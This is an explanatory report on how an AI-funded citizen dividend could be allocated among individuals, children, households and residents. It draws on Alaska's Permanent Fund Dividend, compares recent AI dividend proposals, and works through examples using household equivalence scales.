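# Choosing the Unit of Allocation for an AI-Funded Citizen Dividend: Individuals, Households, Children and Residents

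## What a citizen dividend is and what has to be decided

A citizen dividend is a regular cash payment that a government makes to all members of a community, usually in equal amounts, from income on something they own or tax in common. Alaska has paid one out of its oil wealth since 1982. Politicians, economists and some AI companies now propose a dividend funded by the wealth artificial intelligence creates, though no government yet pays one on a large scale.

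A citizen dividend differs from two similar policies. A means-tested benefit goes only to people whose income or savings fall below a line, and it shrinks as they earn more, whereas a citizen dividend is paid regardless of income or savings. A subsistence basic income is also universal, but its designers start from what a person needs to live on and then look for the money, while the size of a dividend depends on how much money is available. Alaska's dividend in 2026 was $1,200 for the year, or $100 a month.

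A government could fund an AI dividend by taxing AI companies every year, or by taking shares in them and paying out the return. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) sorts proposals for sharing AI wealth by how much control citizens would get over the capital that produces it. With a universal basic income, citizens get cash and influence companies only through the politicians they elect. With a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund, the public also votes as a shareholder. With universal basic capital, each person holds shares directly. A sovereign wealth fund doesn't have to pay citizens cash, and while Alaska's pays dividends, Norway's supports public services. Senator Bernie Sanders's June 2026 bill combines tax and ownership by creating an American AI fund and charging large AI companies a one-time tax, paid in new stock, until the public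 holds half of each company.

### The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend

Alaska's program is the longest-running example, and much of the evidence on how people respond to a dividend comes from it. In 1969 the state leased oil land on the North Slope for $900 million and spent the proceeds on infrastructure and social programs. With a pipeline under construction and much larger royalties on the way, voters amended the state constitution in 1976, by 75,588 to 38,518. Since then at least a quarter of the state's mineral revenue has gone into a permanent fund whose principal legislators may invest but not spend. By the end of April 2026 the fund held more than $89.3 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. The state now draws 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value each year, according to the corporation's *Alaska Celebrates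 the Fund's First 50 Years*. The draw pays for both the dividend and public services, so a larger dividend leaves less for services such as schools.

Under the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Permanent Fund Dividend Statutes and Regulations* (2021), each eligible individual receives one dividend a year, and a parent or guardian claims on behalf of a child. The amount is the same for a newborn and a retiree, and does not depend on income, marriage or household size. Eligibility depends mainly on a year's residence.

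| Year | Dividend per person | Recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | 625,912 | $2,055 million |
| 2023 | $1,312 | 624,354 | $819 million |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 624,489 | $1,063 million |
| 2025 | $1,000 | more than 600,000 | $685 million (budgeted) |
| 2026 | $1,200 | nearly 600,000 | $674 million (budgeted, for the first $1,000 each) |

The figures through 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*, and the 2026 amount comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026). Some payments include one-off "energy relief," such as $298.17 in 2024 and $200 in 2026. Legislators added the $200 to share a rise in oil revenue during the U.S.-Iran war, according to the Alaska radio station KSTK (2026). The remaining $1,000 of the 2026 dividend matched the 2025 dividend, which the reporter Mark Sabbatini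 described as the smallest since 1982 after adjusting for inflation.

The swings are partly political. A formula set the payment until 2016, when legislators facing a budget shortfall began choosing the amount themselves. The formula is still in state law, but legislators don't have to follow it (Brooks 2025, *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*).

### Four decisions inside "an equal share for everyone"

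"An equal share for everyone" sounds like a complete rule, but a government that adopts it still has four things to settle.

A government that pays a citizen dividend has to make four decisions. The first is the unit of allocation, meaning the person or group that holds one share, which could be an adult, a person of any age or a household. The second is how much each unit counts for. A per-head share gives everyone the same amount, but the government could count a child as half or adjust for household size with an equivalence scale, a set of weights for how much more a larger household needs. The third is whose account receives the money, because the payee can differ from the person who holds the share, as when the share belongs to a baby. The fourth is which citizens, residents, recent arrivals and people who have moved away to include.

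Alaska's legislature answered these questions twice in two years, and the answers had little in common.

| Decision | 1980 law | Since 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to count | Residents aged 18 and over | Residents of any age |
| How much each counts for | $50 for each year of residence since 1959 | One equal share |
| Whose account | The adult's | The adult's, or a parent's on behalf of a child |
| Where membership ends | Anyone resident for part of the year, with a smaller sum for fewer months | Six months' residence at first, now a full calendar year |

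Suppose one couple has lived in Alaska since statehood in 1959 and has no children at home, while another arrived two years ago with two children. Under the 1980 law, the older couple would have received $2,100 together, based on 21 units of $50 for each spouse, and the newcomers $200. With the $1,000 per person that Alaska actually paid in 1982, the older couple would have received $2,000 and the newcomers $4,000. Legislators could honestly describe either rule as sharing the state's oil wealth with its people, even though they favored different couples.

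Alaska's 1980 scheme never paid out. Two residents who had arrived in 1978 sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the U.S. Supreme Court held that the state had no legitimate reason to rank its residents by how many years they had lived there since 1959. The legislature then switched to equal payments.

Counting children also mattered a good deal. The state paid 470,897 dividends in 1982, and the 1980 census had counted only 270,265 adults. If the same money had gone only to those adults, each would have received roughly $1,740, though the population grew between 1980 and 1982. A childless couple would have received about $3,480 instead of $2,000. A couple with two children would have received about $3,480 instead of $4,000, and a lone parent with one child would also have received less.

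### The fixed pool and the guaranteed amount

Underneath the equal payment is a division:

*D* = *P* / *N*

*D* is the dividend per person, *P* is the pool of money and *N* is the number of recipients. Under Alaska's statute, the commissioner of revenue takes the fund income set aside for dividends, adds money left over from earlier years, subtracts unpaid past dividends and the program's costs, and divides the result by the number of eligible people. A March 1982 paper in the files of the Alaska Legislature (1982) put the pool at half of the fund's distributable income, with no minimum payment.

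The pool is fixed, so each added recipient lowers every share. One extra recipient in 2024 would have cost each of the others only about a quarter of a cent. From one year to the next, the size of the pool matters far more than the number of recipients. Between 2022 and 2023, the dividend fell by 60 percent while the number of recipients barely changed. Over decades, the number of recipients does matter, because it rose by a third between 1982 and 2024. The 2024 pool split among the 1982 number would have paid $2,257 each instead of $1,702.

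A family that has a baby, or moves into the state and waits out the residence period, gains almost a whole extra share for each new recipient, while hundreds of thousands of strangers lose a quarter of a cent each. Nobody has a reason to weigh that loss when deciding whether to have a child or move. As voters, though, the same people have a reason to want fewer recipients. Alaska's lawyers made a related argument in *Zobel*, warning that residents who expected population growth to dilute their shares would press for quick, risky returns from the fund while the shares were still large. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that even if this were true, it could not justify extra payments for years of residence before the law existed.

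With a pool, raising some recipients' weights also lowers the payments to others. A person with weight *w* receives *w* × *P* divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose 75 adults and 25 children share $100,000. With equal weights, everyone gets $1,000. If a child counts for half, an adult gets about $1,143 and a child $571, so a childless couple gains $286 and a couple with two children loses $571.

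Alternatively, the government can guarantee each person a sum *G*, in which case the cost, *G* × *N*, grows with the number who qualify. Alaska's legislators ordinarily set a pool, as Brooks notes, but in 2025 they promised $1,000 a person. They considered both methods for the following year's budget, according to the Alaska Legislature's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). The House approved a fixed pool of $992.4 million, enough for an estimated $1,500 a person. The Senate replaced it with the amount needed to pay $1,000 a person, an estimated $674.1 million, and that version became law.

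The two differ in who bears the risk of a wrong headcount. If 700,000 people had qualified under the House plan, each would have received about $1,418 and the state would still have spent $992.4 million. With a guarantee of $1,500, everyone would have received the full sum and the state would have spent $1.05 billion. Officials have to estimate *N* because they request the money before they have finished checking applications, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2023 PFD Annual Report*. The House and Senate figures imply different headcounts, about 662,000 and 674,000.

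A family deciding whether to have a baby would gain about one full payment under either a pool or a guarantee. The cost falls on the other recipients under a pool and on the treasury under a guarantee.

Sanders's plan would divide a pool of money among recipients. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, so the estimate holds only if fewer than 350 million people share it. The country has roughly 340 million people. The pool would also be more volatile than Alaska's, because the bill would average the fund's month-end values over a single year, while Alaska averages its fund's value over five. A slump in AI stocks would therefore reduce people's payments quickly.

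### A return on property or help with living costs

How to settle the four decisions depends on why the government pays the dividend. The two main reasons lead to different designs.

One justification treats the dividend as a return on common property. The stated purposes of Alaska's 1980 law included giving residents a share of the wealth from the "natural resources belonging to them as Alaskans." Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), applies the same reasoning to AI and cites Alaska's dividends as a precedent: "When a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in that wealth." He argues that AI is a public resource because companies built it from humanity's books, code, art and conversation. If that is right, each owner should get an equal share regardless of income, marital status or living arrangements, just as a shareholder's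 dividend doesn't depend on whom she lives with.

The property argument needs another premise to justify equal shares, because owners can hold unequal stakes and people contributed very unequally to the text and code behind AI. Alaska tried to reward contribution in 1980 and lost in court. The missing premise is that ownership comes from membership alone, which raises the question of which group's members count. Sanders's premise is about humanity, but his payments would go to people in the United States.

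Alaska's dividend is closer to a right that comes with being a resident than to ordinary property. A resident who moves away for good stops receiving it. Residents may not sell future dividends to a private buyer, and when one dies, the estate can collect at most a last payment or so.

The other answer is that the dividend is income support, in which case payments should follow need. Someone who lives alone pays the full rent and heating bill, so each member of a couple needs less than a single person does. A poor family needs the money more than a rich one, and a child's payment should reflect what the child costs and go to whoever does the caring. Alaska's 2026 energy relief shows how poorly a per-head rule fits this aim. It paid $200 per person, so a household of five got $1,000 and a person living alone got $200, although five people in one house don't use five times as much fuel.

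An equal payment still helps with need, because it is a larger share of a smaller income. A $1,200 payment is 6 percent of a $20,000 income and 0.6 percent of a $200,000 one. Keithley (2026) defends Alaska's program on this ground in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response to high prices*. He cites federal survey figures for 2024 in which the top fifth of American households averaged about $10,200 in income from property and the middle fifth about $1,300, and he argues that the dividend gives ordinary Alaskans some of the cushion that wealthier people already have. That is a good reason to pay a dividend, but it doesn't show that equal shares are the best way to spend a given pool on need. A payment that shrank with income would give more of the same money to the people high prices hurt most.

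Sanders's bill contains both aims in one sentence. The fund's money would provide direct payments to the American people and secure a "decent and dignified standard of living" for every man, woman and child. The bill leaves it to Congress to work out how.

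## Who would be paid under current AI dividend proposals

Senator Sanders's 38-page bill covers who gets the money in a single sentence. Most other AI dividend plans identify recipients only by a phrase such as "every citizen" or "Americans." The few that are more specific differ on whether children get anything.

### What Sanders's bill leaves to Congress

The other provisions of the U.S. Senate bill define which companies owe the tax, create a seven-member commission to manage and vote the shares, require companies with other lines of business to split off their AI operations, and try to prevent companies from avoiding the tax by reincorporating abroad. None of them specifies a minimum age, the size of each recipient's share of the dividend, who would receive the payments, or who counts as a resident. The commission would have no power over payments. Congress would settle these matters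 in later laws, "in such manner as Congress may provide."

The bill's sentence on recipients describes two groups, "the American people" for the payments and "every man, woman and child in the United States" for the decent standard of living. A citizen living in Paris belongs to the first group but not the second. A Mexican nurse on a work visa in Houston belongs to the second, but whether she belongs to the first is debatable. Only the second phrase mentions children. The bill's opening findings are also ambiguous, since they cite both Alaska's dividend, which goes to residents of any age, and OpenAI's idea of a fund for "every citizen."

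People describing the bill have filled the gap differently. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said the payment would go to "everyone in America." Munis (2026), in *Make AI work for ordinary people*, reported yearly checks for every American, while Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reported dividends for taxpayers. The Congressional Research Service described payments to the public, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). The reporters were probably using these words loosely, but taken literally, a payment to taxpayers would miss most children and many retirees and low earners, who owe no income tax. The phrase from Sanders's office is the best guide to what he intends, but it wouldn't bind Congress.

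### What $350 billion comes to

The table divides the $350 billion a year behind Sanders's estimate five ways, using rounded counts consistent with recent Census Bureau estimates. The citizen counts are the roughest because the bureau estimates citizenship from a survey.

| One share for each | Number of shares | Each share | Adult living alone | Couple with two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 340 million | $1,030 | $1,030 | $4,120 |
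| Citizen | 315 million | $1,110 | $1,110 | $4,440 |
| Adult | 267 million | $1,310 | $1,310 | $2,620 |
| Adult citizen | 240 million | $1,460 | $1,460 | $2,920 |
| Household | 132 million | $2,650 | $2,650 | $2,650 |

(The last two columns assume that everyone in the household is a citizen.)

Sanders's promise of "more than $1,000" fits all five rows, so the number alone doesn't reveal which rule he has in mind.

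Excluding children would affect other people's payments more than excluding noncitizens would. The United States has about 73 million children and about 25 million residents who aren't citizens, so excluding children would raise everyone else's payment by about 27 percent, while excluding noncitizens would raise it by about 8 percent. Citizenship rules would still matter a great deal to the people they exclude. A noncitizen couple with one child who is a citizen would receive $3,090 if every resident held a share, $1,110 if every citizen did, and nothing if only adult citizens did.

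Paying the same amount to every household, rather than to every person, favors small households. Each household would get $2,650, whereas per-person payments would give $1,030 to someone living alone, $2,060 to a couple and $3,090 to a household of three.

At today's valuations, the fund could pay out at most $350 billion, less running costs. The bill allows Congress to spend that money on health care, education and housing as well as on checks, and every $100 billion spent on services would reduce each resident's payment by about $294. The payment would also rise or fall with the market, by about $147 per resident for each trillion-dollar change in the fund's value.

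Raising the cash is a harder problem. The bill bars payouts that would force the fund to sell its shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from shareholder dividends, Roll Call reported. Because the public would own half of each company and the other owners would collect dividends at the same rate, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion in all to send $350 billion to the fund. Many of the most valuable AI companies were not profitable when Sanders introduced the bill, as Munis noted. Asked about this, Sanders replied that the public couldn't lose money on shares it hadn't paid for. That is true, but the fund would still need dividends to pay people.

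### Citizens of any age, or only adults

In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman proposed an American Equity Fund, financed by an annual tax on large companies, payable in shares, and an annual tax on privately held land. Every citizen over 18 would receive money and company shares each year, while children would receive nothing. Altman estimated that after a decade this could be worth about $13,500 a year to each of 250 million adults.

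OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a public wealth fund would give a stake in AI-driven growth to "every citizen," including people with no money in financial markets. Read literally, that has no age limit and covers even babies. This may not be deliberate, since people often write "every citizen" when they are thinking of adults. A stake also differs from a payment, because an adult could sell a share or spend its return, while a young child would need someone else to hold it.

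James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the U.S. Senate in Texas in 2026, used similar words. *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an "AI Dividend" at the Center* (Knight, 2026) reports that under his plan every American citizen would own a piece of the AI companies. Talarico told a crowd in Arlington that if the companies are going to use people's ingenuity and intellectual property, "then we want our royalty checks." Royalties are an awkward model for equal shares among citizens because they go to whoever made the work, which would include many foreigners and exclude infants.

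Talarico also wants a permanent, larger Child Tax Credit, a child supplement that gives parents extra money because a child lives with them. If children also held dividend shares, parents would get money for the same child from both the dividend and the credit, while if they didn't, the credit could make up for the missing share. Judging whether the plan is generous to families therefore requires knowing whether children would hold shares.

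The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI, proposes the largest sums. In July 2026 it published Plan A, a year-by-year account of how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down and share the gains. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The project's writers put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to a summary of an interview by Rodriguez and Cox.

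In the scenario, the U.S. government charges fees for permits to run AI chips and robots and pays most of the proceeds to "all American adults," as quoted in Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*. The published accounts of the amounts don't match:

- Benzinga reported $45,000 a person in 2032, $1 million by 2035 and $10 million by 2040.
- In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's writing, gave $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035.

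Part of the gap may arise because Alexander's figures adjust for a steep fall in prices. The scenario ties the dividend to the production of computing power, which grows very fast. Neither set of figures is a forecast of what an actual dividend would pay.

An adults-only rule is easier to defend when the dividend is enormous than when it is small. With $1 million per adult, a couple with two children would receive $2 million, the same as a couple with none. If the government divided the same pool among residents of every age, each would get about $785,000 and the family of four about $3.1 million. The extra money would make little difference to the family's welfare, since $2 million a year is already ample for raising two children. For a family in the Sanders table, moving from per-resident to per-adult shares would cost $1,500 a year, which a poor family would notice.

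The scenario is the only plan here that also pays people outside the United States. Benzinga reported that about 4 billion adults in other countries would get an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is left out because it would have its own AI boom. An American adult would get about 37 times as much as an adult abroad at first, and 100 times as much by 2035.

### Payments that depend on job losses

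Some AI dividend plans would pay only if AI puts people out of work. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, published one in April 2026 while running for the U.S. House. It would send direct payments to Americans "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers," according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. The money would come from a tax on AI use, public shares in the leading AI companies and changes to the tax code, and some of it would go to job training and AI oversight.

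His condition determines when payments start, not who receives them. A surge in unemployment could trigger equal checks for everyone, including people whose jobs are safe. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposed a similar trigger, with an index of job disruption setting off a tax on corporate equity. Mills was building on Altman's 2021 idea.

Other schemes pay people who have lost work to AI. A group of nonprofits has launched a pilot, also named the AI Dividend, that pays $1,000 a month for a year to workers displaced by AI, according to Gadget Review's *Laid Off by AI?*. Call center staff, copywriters, journalists and data workers can qualify, as can people who lost pay or opportunities rather than a job. The organizers want $3 million from AI companies to expand the pilot, enough to pay 250 people for a year before running costs. The pilot is a targeted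 benefit rather than a citizen dividend, because applicants have to show that AI caused their loss, which may be difficult for a copywriter whose clients stopped calling.

In an essay quoted by Roll Call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labor, "a significant fraction of the labor force" will probably need long-term income support. He named universal basic income and investment accounts for everyone as possible tools. These would also pay people who never had a job, although his argument concerns workers who lose income.

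Two bills from September 2026 would direct money to workers and public services. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that AI models process. The tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care if AI causes mass unemployment. *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, 2026) announced a bill to create a federal trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities. Lawmakers who write bills like these have to decide who counts as a jobseeker or which towns get a new child care center, but they can avoid deciding whether a baby holds a share.

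The White House hasn't named any recipients either. President Trump told reporters in June 2026 that "pieces could be given to the American public," and he has discussed government stakes with AI companies, but nobody had published details by July, according to IANS. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported putting any shares into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put them into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, Munis reported. Bessent's idea would reverse Altman's rule by benefiting children and leaving out most adults.

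### Starting with the fund

Liam Byrne, a British member of Parliament, would create a public fund before deciding whom to pay. *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) calls for a National AI Dividend Fund, a permanent public wealth fund that would take a share of the gains when public money, infrastructure or data help AI companies make a profit. Byrne worries that British voters will turn against data centers, as many Americans have, and cites polling in which just 7 percent of the public expected AI's benefits to be shared fairly.

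If the aim is to win consent, money paid into people's own accounts will probably persuade them more than a rising balance in a national fund. Paying adults directly would also make sense, since they are the ones who vote and object to planning applications. A government that wanted to raise children's living standards would have no reason to pay only adults.

Another early case for a dividend, Jay Chaudhary's *The New Commons* (Capita, 2025), also puts off these questions, describing how to distribute the money as one of the "questions for another day." Chaudhary argues for cash paid "directly to people," on the model of resource dividends in Alaska and Alberta. He expects AI systems to improve themselves until the wealth they generate can no longer be traced to any particular person's effort, and he concludes that no person or company can justly keep it.

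His argument points toward equal shares for people of every age, because if nobody earned the wealth, a newborn's claim to it is as good as an engineer's. It gives no reason to exclude people in other countries, so a government that did so would need a separate justification. Under Talarico's royalty argument, which depends on who contributed, the engineer would receive more.

### A draft that names its recipients

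*The Universal Dividend Act* by segyges is a privately written bill with no sponsor in Congress. It would pay everyone about $190 a month at first, using general federal spending rather than money from AI. segyges estimates the first year's cost at about $700 billion, which implies roughly 307 million recipients.

The draft settles all four decisions. Every citizen and national of the United States holds one equal share, regardless of age. (Most nationals who are not citizens are from American Samoa.) Adults choose the account that receives their money. A child's money goes to the parent or guardian the child mainly lives with, or to the foster parent if the child is in care. Minors whom a court has declared independent collect their own. Payments stop for people who spend too little time in the country, except soldiers, diplomats and other federal employees posted abroad, and their families.

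A person passes the presence test if their days in the United States this year, plus a third of last year's days and a sixth of the days from the year before, total at least 183. Someone who spends 122 days in the country every year passes, because 122 plus about 41 plus about 20 makes 183. A citizen could therefore live abroad for two thirds of every year and still receive the dividend.

Two clauses conflict for some newborns. One entitles a baby to payments from the first full month after birth. The other, the presence test, would suspend those payments if read literally, because a baby born after July 2 can't spend 183 days in the country before the year ends and has no earlier years to count. The Treasury could fix this by regulation, but the conflict is still a useful warning for Congress because the proposal was plainly meant to include babies.

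The draft also combines the two methods of setting the amount, the fixed pool and the guarantee. Each October the Treasury would divide a pool by the number of eligible people, then hold the payment steady for 12 months even if more people became eligible. The Treasury would cover the cost of a baby born in November until the following October, when the next division would spread that cost across all the other recipients. The draft sets aside an extra 5 percent of projected payments for people who join between divisions.

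The table sets the plans next to one another. A dash marks a point that the statements quoted above don't settle.

| Plan | Who holds a share | Whose account | Where membership ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's American Equity Fund (2021) | Citizens over 18 | The adult's | Citizenship |
| Capita (2025) | "People" | — | — |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund (2026) | Every citizen | — | Citizenship |
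| Bores (2026) | Americans, once AI displaces workers | — | — |
| Sanders (2026) | "The American people" | Left to Congress | Left to Congress |
| Plan A (2026) | American adults, with less for adults abroad | — | Worldwide, except China |
| Byrne (2026) | The public jointly | The fund's | United Kingdom |
| Talarico (2026) | Every American citizen | — | Citizenship |
| Universal Dividend Act (draft) | Citizens and nationals of any age | The adult's, or the custodial parent's | Citizens and nationals who pass the presence test |

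Everyone who has put a figure on an AI dividend has given it per person, with no adjustment for household size.

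## Adjusting payments for household size

People save money by sharing a home, and economists call these savings household economies of scale. A flat dividend of $1,000 a person therefore goes further for people who share a home than for people who live alone.

How much people save by living together depends on what they buy. Two people who each travel 100 miles in their own cars drive 200 miles in total. If they share one car and ride together for half the distance it covers, it goes about 133 miles. They save less on food, because each still eats a full dinner even though they throw less away. Browning, Chiappori and Lewbel (2006), in *Estimating Consumption Economies of Scale, Adult Equivalence Scales, and Household Bargaining Power*, use examples like these to show that the degree of sharing differs from one kind of spending to another.

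Housing matters most because it is expensive and easy to share. *Consumption Patterns, Inflation, and Household Welfare* (Pezer, Sologon and colleagues, 2025) examined the budgets of 762,442 households in 23 EU countries between 2010 and 2020. Housing made up 32 to 44 percent of spending, with smaller shares in larger households. Food's share rose with household size, from about 15 percent for people living alone to 21 percent for households of three or more. When rents rise faster than other prices, sharing a home saves more. In Ireland, housing's share of spending doubled between 1987 and 2015, and *Equivalisation (once again)* (Doorley, Duggan and colleagues, 2025) suggests this is one reason some of its estimates of what larger households need fell over the same years.

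### The standard scales

On an equivalence scale, one adult living alone counts as 1. If a couple counts as 1.5, they need $30,000 to live as well as a single person on $20,000.

The usual choice in Europe is the OECD-modified scale, which dates from the mid-1990s and is named after the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It counts the first adult as 1, each further person aged 14 or over as 0.5 and each younger child as 0.3, according to *The equivalence scales*, a definition from Poland's statistics office, GUS. A couple with two children under 14 therefore counts as 2.1. The UK government also uses this scale, according to the Social Metrics Commission (2019), a British group that studies poverty measurement. The Czech Statistical Office still ranked households by it in *Household Income and Living Conditions* (2026).

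The OECD's own income statistics mostly use a different scale, the square root of the number of people in the household. A family of four counts as 2, whatever the members' ages.

Many scales fit a general formula:

*m* = (*A* + *cK*)ˢ

*A* is the number of adults, *K* is the number of children, *c* is how much a child counts compared with an adult, and *s* is how fast needs grow with household size. Sharing a home saves nothing when *s* is 1, and extra people add no costs when it is 0. The square-root scale has *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5. The OECD-modified scale doesn't fit the formula exactly. With *s* at about 0.585 and *c* at about 0.78, the formula matches its weights for a couple and a couple with two children, but gives a lone parent with two children 1.73 instead of 1.6.

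The same formula covers the simplest ways to divide a dividend. When *s* = 1, setting *c* = 1 gives everyone an equal share, *c* = 0 limits payments to adults, and *c* = 0.5 gives children half shares. Setting *s* = 0 gives every household the same payment.

### Ten households sharing $21,000

Suppose ten households, with 15 adults and six children, share $21,000. Four are single adults, three are couples, two are couples with two young children, and one is a lone parent with two young children. The OECD-modified scale gives these household types weights of 1, 1.5, 2.1 and 1.6 respectively, and the weights of all ten households add up to 14.3. A single adult therefore gets $21,000 / 14.3, or about $1,469, and a couple gets 1.5 times as much.

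| Rule | Single adult | Couple | Couple, two children | Lone parent, two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per head | $1,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Adults only | $1,400 | $2,800 | $2,800 | $1,400 |
| Half shares for children | $1,167 | $2,333 | $3,500 | $2,333 |
| Flat sum per household | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 | $2,100 |
| Square-root weights | $1,503 | $2,125 | $3,005 | $2,603 |
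| OECD-modified weights | $1,469 | $2,203 | $3,084 | $2,350 |

Dividing each payment by the household's OECD-modified weight gives the sum that would raise a single adult's living standard by as much.

| Rule | Single adult | Couple | Couple, two children | Lone parent, two children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per head | $1,000 | $1,333 | $1,905 | $1,875 |
| Adults only | $1,400 | $1,867 | $1,333 | $875 |
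| Half shares for children | $1,167 | $1,556 | $1,667 | $1,458 |
| Flat sum per household | $2,100 | $1,400 | $1,000 | $1,313 |
| Square-root weights | $1,503 | $1,417 | $1,431 | $1,627 |
| OECD-modified weights | $1,469 | $1,469 | $1,469 | $1,469 |

With equal shares per head, the couple with two children gains almost twice as much as the single adult after adjusting for needs, because each child brings in $1,000 but adds only 0.3 of a single adult's needs. Single adults would gain the least under any scale that allows for savings from sharing, because a household of *n* people with weight *m* gets the equivalent of *n*/*m* × $1,000 for a single adult, which is more than $1,000 whenever *m* is less than *n*.

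If only adults get shares, the lone parent gains the least, less than half as much as the childless couple. With a flat sum per household, the couple with two children gains the least, less than half as much as the single adult. Among the rules that ignore who lives with whom, giving children half shares produces the smallest gaps between households.

Because the pool is fixed, switching from equal shares to OECD-modified weights moves money between households. Each single adult gains $469 and each childless couple gains $203, while each couple with children loses $916 and the lone parent loses $650. Every household with children loses here, although people often describe household-size adjustments as a way of matching payments to need.

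### How economists estimate the weights

The official scales have a weak basis. Experts chose the OECD-modified weights, and Doorley and colleagues describe such scales as "largely ad-hoc." Ireland's national scale gives each further adult a weight of 0.66 and each child 0.33, which researchers took from the relative size of Irish welfare payments in the mid-1980s. If Ireland used that scale to set a dividend, it would base payments on old relative welfare rates rather than on a measure of need.

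Economists have tried to do better by studying what families buy. The oldest method goes back to Ernst Engel, a nineteenth-century German statistician who noticed that people spend a smaller share of their money on food as they get richer. Economists who use his method treat two households as equally well off if they spend the same share on food. A simple version is:

food share = *a* − *b* ln *Y* + *dK*

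*Y* is total spending and *K* is again the number of children. Suppose *b* is 0.10 and *d* is 0.02. One child then raises a couple's food share by 2 percentage points. To bring the share back down, ln *Y* has to rise by *d*/*b*, or 0.2, which means 22 percent more spending. The economist concludes that a couple with one child needs 1.22 times as much as a childless couple.

Engel's method probably exaggerates the cost of young children, because much of what they consume is food. If new parents received exactly enough money to cover the baby's costs, they could live as they did before. But the family would spend a larger share of its budget on food, so an economist using Engel's method would wrongly conclude that the parents needed more money.

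Erwin Rothbarth's 1943 method estimates the cost of a child from spending on goods that only adults consume, such as alcohol or adult clothing. If a couple spent $200 a month on them before having a child and $150 afterward, the cost of the child is the extra income that would bring them back to $200. But new parents may spend less on these goods because they are too tired to go out, even if they have plenty of money. Surveys also record spending on alcohol and tobacco poorly, and the method can't measure the cost of a second adult.

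A third option is to estimate a demand system, a set of equations for every kind of spending at once. It uses more information, but the answers depend heavily on how economists set it up. Doorley and colleagues applied several methods to the same Irish survey from 2015:

- Engel's method, using food, gave a child a weight of 0.36.
- Rothbarth's method, using alcohol, gave 0.32.
- A standard demand system gave 0.17.
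- The same demand system gave 0.01 after the economists used household income to correct for errors in recorded spending and for unobserved tastes.

The corrected version also gave a second adult a weight of only 0.12. A family of four would then need about 14 percent more than a person living alone, which is hard to believe. But most of the study's other child weights were also below the official 0.30, so the OECD-modified scale may overstate what children cost in Ireland.

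Researchers can also estimate the cost of children by asking people to rate how easily their household makes ends meet. In *Parenting on a Budget*, an OECD working paper, Rapp and Thévenon (2025) used both a European survey of this kind and spending records. From the survey, they calculated how much more income parents would need to give the same rating as similar people without children. Across countries and methods, the first child cost between 20 and 75 percent as much as a single adult. Estimates from spending were on average half as large as those from people's own ratings.

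The weight given to children changes the payments a lot. If the adult weights stayed the same, the lone parent would get $2,146 if every child in the ten households counted as 0.2, and $3,088 if every child counted as 0.75.

The OECD-modified scale fits lone parents particularly poorly because it counts each of their children as 0.3, the same as anyone else's. Judging by people's own ratings, Rapp and Thévenon found that a lone parent's child costs about 60 percent as much as a single adult, twice as much as a couple's child. A parent and a teenager usually can't share a bedroom as a couple can, and a lone parent has less time and may have to pay for childcare. If each of the lone parent's children in the example counted as 0.6, the scale-adjusted payment would be about $3,100, slightly more than the $3,000 from equal shares.

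People's answers can also be misleading. Some parents may rate their finances more favorably because they enjoy having children, or because they compare themselves with other parents. Estimates of the savings from sharing tend to be larger when the question is about the lowest income a household could manage on than when it is about how easily the household makes ends meet.

Svavarsdottir, Asgeirsdottir and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence scales revisited*, also used the lowest-income question, but followed the same European households over time instead of comparing different ones. They put a couple at 1.18 and a couple with two children at 1.35, according to a summary of earlier work by Pezer and colleagues. For the United States, Hou, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Raising a Child*, used reported life satisfaction to estimate that a first child raises a couple's needs by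 18 percent, compared with 20 percent under the OECD-modified scale.

Pezer and colleagues estimated their own weights for adults and children. One set is based on the minimum each household needs to get by. Another is based on what a single adult would have to spend to be as well off as each type of family. The table applies these weights to the dividend of $1,000 per person, which is worth $1,000 to a single adult on every scale.

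| Scale | Weight of a couple | Weight of a couple with two children | Value of $2,000 to the couple | Value of $4,000 to the family of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD-modified | 1.50 | 2.10 | $1,333 | $1,905 |
| Square root | 1.41 | 2.00 | $1,414 | $2,000 |
| Pezer and colleagues, minimum needs | 1.45 | 1.96 | $1,382 | $2,046 |
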